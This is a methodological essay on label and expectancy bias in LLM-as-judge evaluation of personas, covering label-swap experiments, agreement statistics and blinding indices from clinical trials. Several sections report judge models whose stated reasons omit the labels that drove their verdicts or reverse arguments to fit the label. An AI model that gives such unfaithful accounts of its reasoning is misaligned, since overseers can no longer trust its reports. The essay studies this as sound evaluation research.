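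The true labels named Queneau, so his fame might have influenced the judgments. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the experiment on the models, first with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", then with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The bias was about the same size each time. When 14 models judged one another's text instead of only GPT-4's, the bias was 25.8 points.

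One of the exercises forbids the letter "e". GPT-4's version broke this rule nine times, though several models' responses described it as following the rule. The models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when it was correctly labelled and 64% of the time when it was labelled as human-written, while the rate for people fell from 39% to 18%. Each figure rests on only about 30 to 40 judgements, but the models' result is still striking because anyone can check the rule by looking for the letter.

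People may have been less affected partly because some paid little attention. Participants who pick at random or don't read the labels make the average bias look smaller. But inattention can't explain why people became stricter about the forbidden letter.

Cues about the source can bias people more than language models, as *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports for judgements of faulty arguments. In *Revealing the source*, people rated answers to emotional problems, then rated the same answers again after learning which ones ChatGPT had written. ChatGPT scored higher than the human authors on authenticity the first time but lower the second. It scored higher on professionalism both times. Some of the change may have come from rating the answers twice.

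Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Label Effects* that people and judge models both trusted the same information more when it was labelled as human-written than when it was labelled as AI-generated. Eye-tracking showed that people relied heavily on the label. The models' attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of the rest, was denser on the label than on the content. The change in trust when the labels were swapped is stronger evidence that labels affect the models' judgments than the attention pattern is, because a model can attend to a word without the word changing its answer.

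Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn this bias from human writing about AI and from training that rewards them for matching human preferences. That would explain why models and people err in the same direction. A judge model may therefore have learned the same expectations as human raters, so it is unlikely to be a neutral check on them.

### Whether judges mention the label

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether this influence shows up in the reasons a judge gives. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose the better of two texts and briefly explain why. The researchers added a sentence about each text, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author", and then swapped these labels between the two texts.

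Dates had the largest effect on GPT-4o. When the first of two factual explanations was labeled 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. With the dates swapped, it chose the first 42% of the time. Yet no label appeared in either judge's reasons, which were about clarity, fluency and completeness.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, used six judges and six kinds of label, with 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. On the stories, swapping the "human" and "language model" labels changed how often a judge chose the first text by 7 to 45 percentage points, depending on the judge. The judges mentioned these labels in their reasons at most 2% of the time.

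Two judges mentioned some of the other labels more often in their reasons. On the factual explanations, Gemma-3-27B mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%. When the labels called the authors educated or uneducated, they mentioned education in 58% and 76%. But on the stories, Qwen3-235B mentioned education in only 13% of its reasons, although swapping those labels moved its choices by 74 points.

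The reverse also happened on the factual explanations, where Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points. A judge's reasons can therefore include a label that had little effect on its choices and omit one that had a large effect.

The design made the judges less likely to mention the label, because they gave their verdict before their reason. For the factual explanations, they were also instructed to consider correctness and clarity, so a reason that mentioned the date would have departed from those criteria. The six judges are now old models, and a current model that reasons at length before it answers might mention the label more often.

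Haverals and Martin's second experiment shows how a model's reasons change with the label. It produced 5,846 pairs of explanations in which one model discussed the same two texts under true and reversed labels. The model's choice flipped in 32.5% of the pairs, and in 96% of those cases at least one of its arguments also reversed. For example, GPT-4o mini praised Queneau's science fiction version for its imaginative setting under the true labels, but criticized it for veering into the absurd when the labels were reversed.

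Each of these explanations would look reasonable on its own. If researchers tell a judge the persona, they can't rule out an expectancy effect by checking that the judge's reasons refer only to the character's behaviour.

### Labels that imply the score

Almost all of these experiments vary who wrote the text, and most of them score quality. A persona label differs because it states the level of the trait that the rater has to score. No published experiment seems to have had raters score a trait in the same text under different stated personas or trait levels, although one could exist as a side check in a study of something else. *PersonaLLM* measured traits but varied only authorship. The role-play test in *Curse of Knowledge* gave every judge the character profiles.

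The closest substitute comes from political science. In 2018, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had ten people read 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos and decide whether each was positive, negative or neutral. They replaced the real party names with others at random, so one coder might read "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" and another the same sentence with the far-right Freedom Party named instead. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with four language models, which read every statement with each of four party names and with none.

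This is closer to a persona study because a party's name, like a persona label, creates an expectation about the answer. Compared with showing no name, the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" verdict by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name lowered it by 15.9. The same statements were about 30 points more likely to count as positive under the Greens' name than under the Freedom Party's. A researcher who compared the two parties' real statements with the names visible could find a difference of that size even if the statements were identical.

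Party names affected the human coders' verdicts only for the two parties at the extremes, but they affected the language models' verdicts for the centre-left and centre-right parties too. The effects were also stronger for the language models. Vallejo Vera and Driggers used a statistical model like the one from the original study, which allows for differences between statements, and found that the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive verdict by 46 percentage points for the language models, compared with 22 for people. The language models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, so newer judges may behave differently.

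Many of the statements were probably vague. "A modern and objective immigration policy" could mean more immigration or less, and the party's name helps a reader decide which. A persona label could similarly help a scorer interpret an ambiguous line such as "Wonderful, another party".

A text that clearly contradicts its label can produce a different effect. One of Germani and Spitale's statements was an argument that Taiwan is an independent country. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, gave it 85% agreement when the author was labeled "a person" and 0% when the author was labeled "a person from China". In this case the judge did state how it had used the label, writing in its reasoning that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle and so shouldn't be arguing for independence.

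DeepSeek understood the statement but penalised it because it didn't fit the supposed author. A judge could likewise mistakenly give the introvert's party story a low score for extraversion because an introvert shouldn't behave that way. The agreement scores can't be used to estimate how common this mistake would be, because DeepSeek had to judge whether it agreed with the statement, not what the statement said.

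The experiments on authorship and model names are a weaker substitute. They show that one sentence about a text's origin can change a judge model's score, and that the judge often doesn't mention it. They don't provide a value for b in the equation, because Claude's authorship of a story isn't evidence that the narrator is sociable. A persona label is more relevant to the score than these labels, so its effect could well be larger. Judges may also mention it more often, since it looks like a legitimate reason for a score.

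Knowing the source or condition will probably affect scores more for some traits than for others. GPT-4 rarely misjudged extraversion in the *PersonaLLM* stories even without a persona label, so a label could have corrected few errors. Its accuracy was 68% for agreeableness and 69% for conscientiousness, and individual human raters were close to chance on conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. A persona label could change scores most on these traits.

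## Does agreement with human raters or a second judge rule out bias?

Few researchers test whether a label changes their judge's scores. More often, they compare the judge with human raters or another company's model and report that the two agree.

Agreement with human raters is a reasonable defence against the charge of bias, because a judge that scored at random, misread the scale or had an odd idea of extraversion would disagree with careful readers. Adding a second judge is an easy way to check for quirks in the first, and verdicts on which the two agree can be more trustworthy. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators compared 175 pairs of dialogues without knowing which condition or model had produced them. Excluding ties, two judge models agreed with the annotators 76% of the time on average. When the two judges also agreed with each other, their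 agreement with the annotators rose to 83%.

Whether agreement rules out an expectancy effect depends on what the human raters knew and which texts they scored.

### Three checks against human raters

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) steered a model towards either end of each Big Five trait, such as "outgoing" or "solitary", and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) fine-tuned models to show one end of a trait, then added the resulting change in weights to other models at various strengths. GPT-4o scored those models' answers to interview questions. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) had a model play fictional characters at opposite ends of hundreds of scales, such as joyful to miserable, and used GPT-4.1-mini to filter out responses that didn't clearly show the intended end.

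| | Feng and colleagues | Sun, Baek and Kim | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3 experts | 10 raters, after a workshop | 4 colleagues or acquaintances |
| Responses | 200 | 400 | 100 |
| What raters saw | Scenario, response, name of one trait pole | "The same annotation process" as the judge | Scenario, response, names of both poles |
| What was hidden | Steering strength, other raters' scores | Not stated | Intended pole, judge's score |
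| How responses were chosen | 5 questions for each of 10 poles at 4 strengths | Not stated | 10 random scales, including unclear and reversed cases |
| Agreement between judge and humans | r = 0.91 on average | r = 0.92 | 73% |

The experts in *PERSONA* used the judge's own rubric, so they knew, for example, that they were rating how outgoing a response was and that this meant high extraversion. They didn't know the steering strength, which ranged from suppressing the trait to strongly amplifying it, so they couldn't tell from the rubric whether a particular response should score high. Feng and colleagues don't say whether they shuffled the responses.

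Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same 200 responses, and its correlation with the experts was within 0.02 of GPT-4.1-mini's for every trait pole. But each pole had only 20 responses, so a correlation of 0.91 for one pole has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.96.

The human raters in *Personality Vector* first took the questionnaire, discussed their results and studied definitions of the traits. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.85. The judge's prompt names and defines the trait but doesn't mention the condition, so raters who saw only the same material would have been blind to the condition. Sun, Baek and Kim don't say whether the raters saw anything else. This preparation probably made the raters more consistent, but it could also have taught them the same stereotypes.

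Geng and colleagues describe the clearest blinding of the three. Their annotators chose one pole, the other, or "hard to say", so two people answering at random would agree a third of the time. The annotators agreed with one another on 76% of responses. The judge's 73% is close to that, and 100 responses are too few to show whether the two rates differ.

The sample also included responses that the judge had placed in the middle of the scale or at the wrong end. These are useful because a rater can't get them right simply by knowing what the model was supposed to do. The results were less favorable than a correlation above 0.9. Of the responses that the judge's filter kept, 79% showed the intended pole according to the annotators, 15% were unclear and 6% showed the opposite pole. The filter also kept 37% of the responses in which the annotators didn't see the intended pole. That may be good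 enough for Geng and colleagues, who averaged over many responses, but it would be a problem for anyone scoring a single story.

### Raters can share an expectation

Suppose the persona instruction in the miniature study fails, so the extraverts' stories are no more extraverted than the introverts'. A judge and a human rater both know the condition, and each gives the extraverts' stories one extra point. Within each condition, each rater's scores have a standard deviation of half a point, and the two raters' scores are uncorrelated. Across both conditions, their scores would still correlate at 0.5, entirely because of the label. If the human were blind and couldn't guess the condition, the correlation would be zero.

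People and judge models both favoured text labelled as human-written in the experiment by Haverals and Martin. Raters can also share an expectation without seeing a label. For example, both people and models may associate sport or parties with extraversion. A shared rubric can add to the problem. If it describes only the high end of a trait, it may mislead people and models in the same way.

A second judge model is more likely than a person to share the first judge's biases. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), scores from two small open-weight judges correlated at 0.53 with each other but at only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. Both judges scored too high on average, by 23 and 10 points. Two scorers in *Stories of Your Life as Others* also shared a bias.

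A judge can agree with people more than with another judge. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), annotators compared steered and ordinary responses without knowing which was which. Kappa was 0.51 between the humans and the judge but 0.39 between judges. The researchers excluded one annotator whose labels were nearly unrelated to those of the other annotators and the judge. If they did so partly because the annotator disagreed with the judge, the exclusion made the judge look better.

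Sometimes the link to human raters is indirect. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used gpt-oss-20b to judge 53 traits and compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on three of them, relying on an earlier study that had checked GPT-4.1-mini against people. Agreement can drop a lot over two such comparisons. If one judge correlates at 0.9 with a second, and the second correlates at 0.9 with people on the same texts, the first judge's correlation with people could be as low as 0.62. The paper presents its check as support for "exploratory mapping", and the check can't support much more than that.

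Agreement with human raters also depends on which humans are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so careless answers don't explain the difference. Agreement with psychologists in a persona study may therefore reveal little about how ordinary users would see the character.

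### Extreme conditions inflate the correlation

Even blind raters' scores can correlate highly when the raters agree on little besides the difference between conditions. Suppose two raters score equal numbers of stories from two conditions on a scale from 0 to 100. Both raters' scores average 20 for the first condition and 80 for the second, with a standard deviation of 10 within each. Their scores are unrelated within each condition, but the gap between the averages produces a high correlation across all the stories.

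Each condition's average is 30 points from the overall average of 50, so the difference between conditions contributes 30², or 900, to the variance of each rater's scores. The spread within conditions contributes 10², or 100. The raters share only the first part, so their correlation is

r = 900 / (900 + 100) = 0.90

They can tell the two conditions apart, but neither can predict which of two extraverts' stories the other will score higher.

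More generally, if B is the variance between conditions, W the variance within them and w the correlation within them, then r = (B + wW) / (B + W). In the table, the standard deviation within each condition is always 10.

| Averages of the two conditions | Overall r with no agreement inside conditions | Overall r with a correlation of 0.5 inside conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
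| 35 and 65 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 45 and 55 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

When the averages are 20 and 80, raters who agree fairly well on individual stories look almost the same as raters who don't agree on them at all.

The steering in *PERSONA* could produce this effect. On one set of prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's average score for "outgoing" rose from 23 at the lowest strength to 98 at the highest. The standard deviation of the four averages was about 30, so if scores at each strength had a standard deviation of 10, the correlation would again be 0.90 even with no agreement within a strength. Feng and colleagues don't report how well the experts and the judge agreed at a fixed strength.

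The results for "self-interested" count in their favour. Steering towards it raised the average only from 5 to 21, and by the same calculation, agreement about steering strength alone would give a correlation of about 0.27. The experts and GPT-4.1-mini correlated at 0.89 on that pole, so they probably agreed about more than steering strength. But the averages come from different prompts and a different scale from the human check, and steering may have had a larger effect on the responses the experts read.

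The 0.92 in *Personality Vector* is harder to interpret because the method of choosing the 400 responses is unknown. The judge gave the fine-tuned models average agreeableness scores of 4.69 in the high condition and 1.33 in the low condition. If the sample had equal numbers of responses from those two models, and scores had a standard deviation of half a point in each condition, the correlation would be 0.92 even with no agreement within either condition. The published correlation is consistent with this kind of sampling but doesn't show that Sun, Baek and Kim used it.

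Some validation studies choose extreme cases. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gave people pairs of responses in which the judge had scored one below 20 and the other above 70. The people agreed with the judge 91% of the time. *Steering at the Source* (2026) similarly paired responses that scored above 80 with responses that scored between 10 and 30.

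Testing a judge on pairs of responses with very different scores can reveal an obvious failure, but it doesn't show whether the judge can detect small differences. In the study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, the responses in each validation pair were more than 50 points apart, while steering the final base model towards humour raised its average score by only about 5 points. The researchers also repeated their method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and obtained very similar steering vectors. This makes a quirk of GPT-4.1-mini less likely to explain the vectors, but it doesn't show whether people would notice the 5-point change.

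Agreement can be much lower on responses without such strong contrasts. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a group of judge models rated 300 responses. The correlation between their ratings of individual responses ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. The sample covered low, middle and high judge scores, and the researchers warn that this widened the range and raised the agreement figures. Averaging the scores for each model raised the correlation for guardedness to 0.78. The contrast with *PERSONA* isn't entirely due to sampling, because the traits also differ, but it shows why a correlation between averages shouldn't be used in place of one for individual texts.

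### Reporting agreement within conditions

Researchers can usually calculate agreement within conditions from the scores they already have. They subtract the judge's average score for each condition from the judge's individual scores in that condition, do the same with the human scores, and correlate the differences. In *PERSONA*, the 200 responses fall into 40 groups of five, one for each combination of pole and strength. Five responses are too few for a useful correlation, but researchers could pool the differences from all 40 groups.

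A low correlation between human and judge scores within a condition can occur even when the judge is good. If every extravert's story is about equally extraverted, the stories differ so little that even two careful people will produce a low correlation. Researchers should therefore also report human-human agreement within conditions, along with the average size of the difference between human and judge scores.

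Agreement across conditions is enough for some claims. If researchers claim only that stronger steering makes responses more outgoing, the judge has to tell the steering strengths apart but doesn't have to rank responses at the same strength. Finer comparisons need more evidence. In the main benchmark result in *PERSONA*, steering scored 9.60 and fine-tuning scored 9.61. The human check doesn't establish that a judge can measure such a small difference, and the experts' ratings didn't test GPT-4o, the judge for that benchmark.

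### When linguists and machines disagree

The poetry experiment in *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* compared three kinds of rater. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to create an introverted and an extraverted poetry expert, and asked both of them questions about Matthew Arnold's "Dover Beach", drawn from a bank of 94. Gemini labelled the responses as introverted or extraverted, a classifier scored them on the Big Five, and linguists assessed their language.

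Gemini tended to label both agents introverts. The classifier also gave both agents low extraversion scores, and the extraverted agent's score was the lower of the two. But the linguists found the correct personality evident in most conversations. Comparing only Gemini with the classifier would have shown two different systems agreeing that the extraverted persona had failed.

The researchers suspect that the classifier and Gemini were biased. The classifier was trained on data from 7,134 introverted and 1,920 extraverted Reddit users. Gemini's most common reason was that a response gave a detailed explanation, which anyone would expect from a poetry expert. It seems to have given little weight to the extraverted agent's longer answers or to its emojis, which appeared in every conversation.

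But the linguists could have been biased instead. The study gives no figures for their verdicts and doesn't say whether they knew which agent they were reading. A linguist who knew that an agent was meant to be extraverted might treat an emoji as confirmation. One of the published comments even treats an opening "yes" as a sign of extraversion. The linguists' disagreement with the machines is good evidence against the machines if the linguists were blind, but otherwise it may reflect what they expected to find.

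### What blind human raters add

Agreement with any competent rater makes it less likely that a judge's scores are random or peculiar to one model. Agreement with blind human raters also shows that people can see the difference between conditions without being told which condition produced each output. This matters most when the judge knew the condition, because the agreement can't come from both having seen the labels.

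Blind raters may disagree with one another, as they did in *PersonaLLM*, so a judge can't be expected to match all of them. Researchers should therefore compare how well the judge agrees with people to how well people agree with one another. The blind annotators in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* agreed with each other 65% of the time when ties were left out, less than the 76% agreement between the judges and the annotators. This result supports the judges more than higher agreement with raters who knew the condition would.

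Even when the human raters are blind, a judge's scores can correlate closely with theirs and still exaggerate the difference between groups. Suppose the judge's scores average 4.4 for the extraverts' stories and 1.9 for the introverts', while the blind human raters' scores average 4.0 and 2.3. The gap is 2.5 points in the judge's scores and 1.7 in the humans'. The correlation could still be close to 1, because stretching all of one rater's scores away from the middle by the same factor doesn't change it.

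Researchers can check whether a judge favors one condition by comparing its average error in each. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) did this for two families of models. Three people rated work that participants had produced with AI help. The raters didn't know which model had helped, what the participants had heard about it, or how the judge had scored the work. On average, the judge's ratings were 0.33 points higher than the humans' for GPT models and 0.15 points higher for Claude models. The difference of 0.18 points wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), but a correlation alone would not have shown it.

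In a persona study, if the judge's scores show a larger gap between conditions than blind raters' scores do, the cause could be an expectancy effect, or the judge may just use the ends of the scale more freely. Equal gaps are more reassuring, but they don't rule out leakage, because blind raters and the judge may both respond to a phrase copied from the persona prompt.

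## How to test whether a judge is guessing the condition

Researchers can ask a judge model to name the condition behind each story. Consistently correct answers show that the stories contain clues to their condition, but not that the judge used those clues when scoring. To test that, researchers have to change the label or the story and check whether the score changes.

### The guess test

In a guess test, the rater scores the texts and then guesses the condition behind each one. With a judge model, the guess needs a second call, because asking for it in the scoring call would reveal the study's design. The second call includes the same masked story and a question such as "The writer had instructions to be an extravert or an introvert. Which was it, and what in the story told you?" The answer options are the two conditions and "don't know".

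Human raters should finish the whole batch before they are asked to guess the condition, or they will start looking for clues to it in the remaining stories. Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021) similarly warn in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* that a badly timed question can raise patients' suspicions.

Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed an index that summarises the guesses in one arm of a trial:

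Bang index = (correct − incorrect) / all answers

If the judge reads 100 extraverts' stories, guesses 70 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and answers "don't know" for the other 10, the index is (70 − 20) / 100, or 0.5. It would be 1 if every guess were right, −1 if every guess were wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses were equally common. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) lists cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.3 for acceptable blinding but describes them as ad hoc. In one of its examples, cardiologists guessed whether an initial interpretation came from an AI or a sonographer. The indices were 0.07 and 0.09, so these raters were close to blind.

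The index for a single arm can be misleading. A judge that answers "extravert" every time gets an index of 1 for the extraverts' stories and −1 for the introverts', although it can't tell them apart. Similarly, in an acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, but 19 of the 21 who received a sham treatment also thought theirs was real.

*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) compares the two arms by taking the share of people in arm A who guess "A" and subtracting the share in arm B who guess "A". For a persona study, this difference is pH − pL from the earlier equation. It estimates what fraction of the label bias could remain after blinding if the judge acts on its guesses as it would on a label. When researchers split the "don't know" answers equally between the two conditions, the difference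 equals the average of the two Bang indices. If both indices are 0.5, half the bias could remain.

An older index, usually called the James index, comes from *An index for assessing blindness in a multi-centre clinical trial* (1996), a paper about a trial of the alcoholism drug disulfiram. It runs from 0 for no blinding to 1 for complete blinding, and treats "don't know" as the best answer. The table compares the three indices. The last row shows the acupuncture trial, and the others are hypothetical.

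| Answers in arm A | Answers in arm B | James | Bang (A, B) | Petroff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 "A", 50 "B" | 50 "A", 50 "B" | 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 50 "A", 50 "don't know" | 50 "B", 50 "don't know" | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 "A", 85 "don't know" | 15 "B", 85 "don't know" | 0.85 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 100 "B" | 100 "A" | 1.00 | −1, −1 | −1 |
| 42 "A" | 19 "A", 2 "B" | 0.44 | 1, −0.81 | 0.10 |

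Petroff and colleagues object that the James index is the same in the first two rows, although the guesses give no information about the arm in the first row and a lot in the second. The index also reaches its best value when everyone guesses wrong, which takes as much information as guessing right.

They also distrust the "don't know" option. In a heart trial, 29% of patients at one site chose it and 72% at another, which they attribute to how staff interacted with patients. A judge model's use of "don't know" probably depends similarly on the wording of the prompt. They would drop the option, even though some patients might then leave the question blank. A judge model is less likely to leave it blank, so a forced choice is a sensible default.

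*A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* criticises blinding indices in general because they depend on arbitrary parameters and can change a lot when a few answers change. Publishing the counts lets readers calculate whichever index they prefer.

Researchers can also add decoys to the judge's answer options. In *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Single-Ascending-Dose Study to Identify a Subperceptual Dose*, researchers told participants they might receive a placebo or any of five drugs, but the only drug in the study was psilocybin. A persona study could list "agreeable" and "no persona" beside its real conditions. If the judge often picks "agreeable" for stories written under an extraverted persona, they convey general friendliness more than extraversion.

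### Why a successful persona is easy to guess

Researchers should expect a high guess rate when the trait is visible, and clinical trials have the same problem when a drug works. Webster and colleagues contrast two patients who correctly guess that they received an antidepressant. One notices a dry mouth, concludes that the pill is real and feels better as a result, while the other feels better first and guesses from that. Only the first patient's guess suggests bias, but a blinding index counts both guesses equally.

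The physician Dave Sackett argued against testing blinding at all, because guesses can reflect outcomes and hunches rather than a failure of blinding. In a stroke trial of aspirin and another drug, sulfinpyrazone, clinicians expected sulfinpyrazone to work better, so they guessed that the patients who did well were taking it. Aspirin was in fact more effective. CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for trials, later stopped asking for tests of blinding. Webster and colleagues think this went too far and recommend asking people why they guessed as they did.

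*Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression* reports the reasons patients gave for guessing their treatment. Of the 26 patients who correctly guessed that they were on placebo, 12 cited a lack of improvement, and another 8 cited both a lack of improvement and few or no side effects. A judge model's reasons for its guesses can be sorted similarly. "She invites the whole band home" refers to behaviour, while "she calls herself naturally outgoing" may indicate that the output echoes the prompt.

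But judge models often leave out what influenced them, as the label experiments showed, so the reasons they give are better treated as possible cues to test. *Assessment of blinding to treatment allocation in studies of a cannabis-based medicine* took this approach with patients, first identifying what was likely to unblind them and then measuring how those factors affected the outcome. In a persona study, that would mean replacing the suspected phrase and scoring the story again.

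Another test is to compare how often the condition is guessed correctly at different strengths. In *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception*, participants identified a 20-microgram dose of LSD in 61% of sessions and a 10-microgram dose in 38%, where chance was 33%. In a steering study, if the judge identifies even the weakest setting, where blind human readers see no difference in the trait, it's probably responding to something else in the text.

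A simple classifier can show how much information about the condition the text contains. In *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026), a classifier was right 32.3% of the time when identifying which of five personas a model had used, against 20% by chance. After the researchers removed the concepts closest to the wording of the persona profiles, accuracy fell to 28.4%, so about two-thirds of the advantage over chance remained. The remaining signal may come from style, as Harbison and Goel point out about text masking. A classifier also can't show whether a judge uses the information.

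Splitting the scores by guess and looking only at the stories whose condition the judge missed can mislead. Webster and colleagues cite a trial of vitamin C for colds that was analysed in a similar way. Some patients recognised the pills by taste, and the apparent benefit disappeared among those who remained blind. However, Loewinger, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* that this kind of analysis can make a helpful treatment look harmful.

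The same thing can happen with an unbiased judge. The judge in the earlier example, who scored only behaviour, gave the extraverts' stories 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1, and the introverts' stories 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5, so the averages differ by 2.0. This judge might later guess "extravert" for every story that scored 4 or 5, and "introvert" for the rest.

| Judge's guess | Extraverts' average | Introverts' average | Gap |
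|---|---|---|---|
| "Extravert" | 4.75 | 5.00 | −0.25 |
| "Introvert" | 1.00 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

Among outputs that received the same guess, the persona now seems to have had the opposite of its intended effect. The guesses came from the scores, so splitting the outputs by guess removes the real difference and leaves mostly the model's two failures. Researchers who want to know how a judge's beliefs affect its scores should therefore assign those beliefs.

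### The label swap

In a label swap, the judge scores every story three times, in separate calls. One prompt labels the writer as instructed to be an extravert, another as instructed to be an introvert, and the third has no label. The prompts are otherwise identical. The table gives hypothetical averages for the two labels.

| | "High" label | "Low" label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-persona texts | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
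| Low-persona texts | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Text effect | 1.1 | 1.1 | |

Comparing different texts under the same label, down each column, gives a text effect of 1.1, and comparing the same texts under different labels, across each row, gives a label effect of 0.5. An unblinded study would show the judge only true labels, so it would report a gap of 1.6 (4.2 minus 2.6).

Loewinger and colleagues describe a similar design for drug trials. It combines drug or control with high or low expectancy, so researchers can compare treatments among people with equal expectations. They suggest a trusted physician might create those expectations, but admit this may not be feasible or ethical. Researchers can give a judge model an expectation in one sentence.

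The label may affect scores more for one set of texts than the other, for example because the introverts' stories are more ambiguous, so researchers should report the average score for all four combinations of text set and label. They should also run some prompts more than once to see how much the scores vary when the prompt is identical.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) adds a placebo label that looks credible but carries no information. In a persona study, the placebo could be "This story comes from collection K." If it moves scores as much as "extravert" does, the judge is reacting to the presence of a label rather than its meaning.

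The experiment used five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on pairs of summaries that one model had written to have the same content. The judges compared each pair under false labels and were then given the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, they changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time. The rate fell to 5–22% when they had to write down evidence first and then score from those notes alone. Some of these changes may have come from the correction itself, since telling a judge that its information was wrong may imply that its verdict was wrong too.

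Tapwal and colleagues' main measure is easy to misread. It is the share of all movement in verdicts that went in the direction the label favoured, so a judge whose verdicts moved very little can still get the maximum of 1. With the ordinary prompt, the share was 1 for true labels and about 0 for false ones, whereas a judge that believed its labels would have followed both. They give no confidence intervals, so the size of each shift in points or percentages would be more useful than the share.

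A label swap measures only the effect of the information that changes. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) lists three layers of information that the judges received about each video clip, including its true condition. The judges scored the same responses again with one of the other layers removed, but they saw the condition label both times, so the comparison can't show how the label affected their scores.

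Comparing the unlabelled scores with the label-swap results can help show whether the judge guesses the condition during blind scoring. Suppose the two groups of texts average 4.1 and 2.7 without labels. This gap of 1.4 is 0.3 larger than the text effect. The earlier equation predicts that 0.3 difference for a judge that guesses the condition correctly 80% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the judge believes the labels and that its own guesses affect its scores in the same way. But a label swap measures only the effect of stated labels. If the judge has already guessed the condition from the story, the bias from that guess will be counted as part of the text effect. A small label effect therefore suggests that stated labels cause little bias, but it doesn't rule out bias from leakage.

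### Sham arms and duplicate texts

A sham comparison uses two arms with identical prompts and different names. The researcher might run the same "extravert" prompt twice, call the results persona A and persona B, and send both through the whole scoring process. With the names hidden, the average gap should be close to zero. If it isn't, a file name, an unshuffled batch or a change of model may have affected one arm. If the judge instead sees the names "extravert" and "introvert", any gap beyond chance comes from the names, because the prompts are identical.

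A sham arm can't detect a judge that guesses the condition from the text, because both arms contain the same giveaways. It also can't show that the judge scores accurately, since a judge that gives every story a 3 will pass.

The same limitation appears in recent null tests of judge models. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of identical answers and counted how often the judges preferred one. In their main study, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B each judged 102 such pairs with a neutral prompt and 102 with a stricter one, and neither model ever expressed a preference.

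With zero errors in 102 pairs, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.9%, the 95% upper limit. For n independent trials with no errors, that limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). It rises to 14% for 20 pairs, so a small null test can't rule out a substantial error rate.

Usami and colleagues also gave the judges pairs in which one answer was better according to the benchmark. Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer 82% of the time with the neutral prompt but only 59% with the stricter one, mostly because it declared many more ties, although both prompts had passed the null test perfectly. A persona study should likewise combine its sham arms with stories that differ clearly in extraversion and others that differ only slightly.

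Pooling results can hide where a judge fails. In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary text but expressed a preference on all 80 pairs of blank answers. The pooled error rate was 67%, but every error was on blank answers. In another test, a judge agreed with the benchmark 80% of the time overall but only 38% of the time on questions about following precise instructions. Persona researchers should therefore report these checks separately for each trait.

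### Separating the trait from its usual signs

To detect a judge that relies on guessing the condition, researchers need texts in which the signs of the condition conflict with the behaviour. They can write four versions of one story, in which the narrator claims to be outgoing or shy and then hosts a party or avoids one. The scores below are hypothetical.

| | Hosts the party | Avoids the party | Effect of behaviour |
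|---|---|---|---|
| "I've always been outgoing" | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| "I've always been shy" | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Effect of the claim | 0.8 | 0.8 | |

The scores for the two consistent stories differ by 3.2 points, and the claim accounts for a quarter of that difference. A judge that relied on the claim to identify the condition would give a high score to both stories with the "outgoing" claim.

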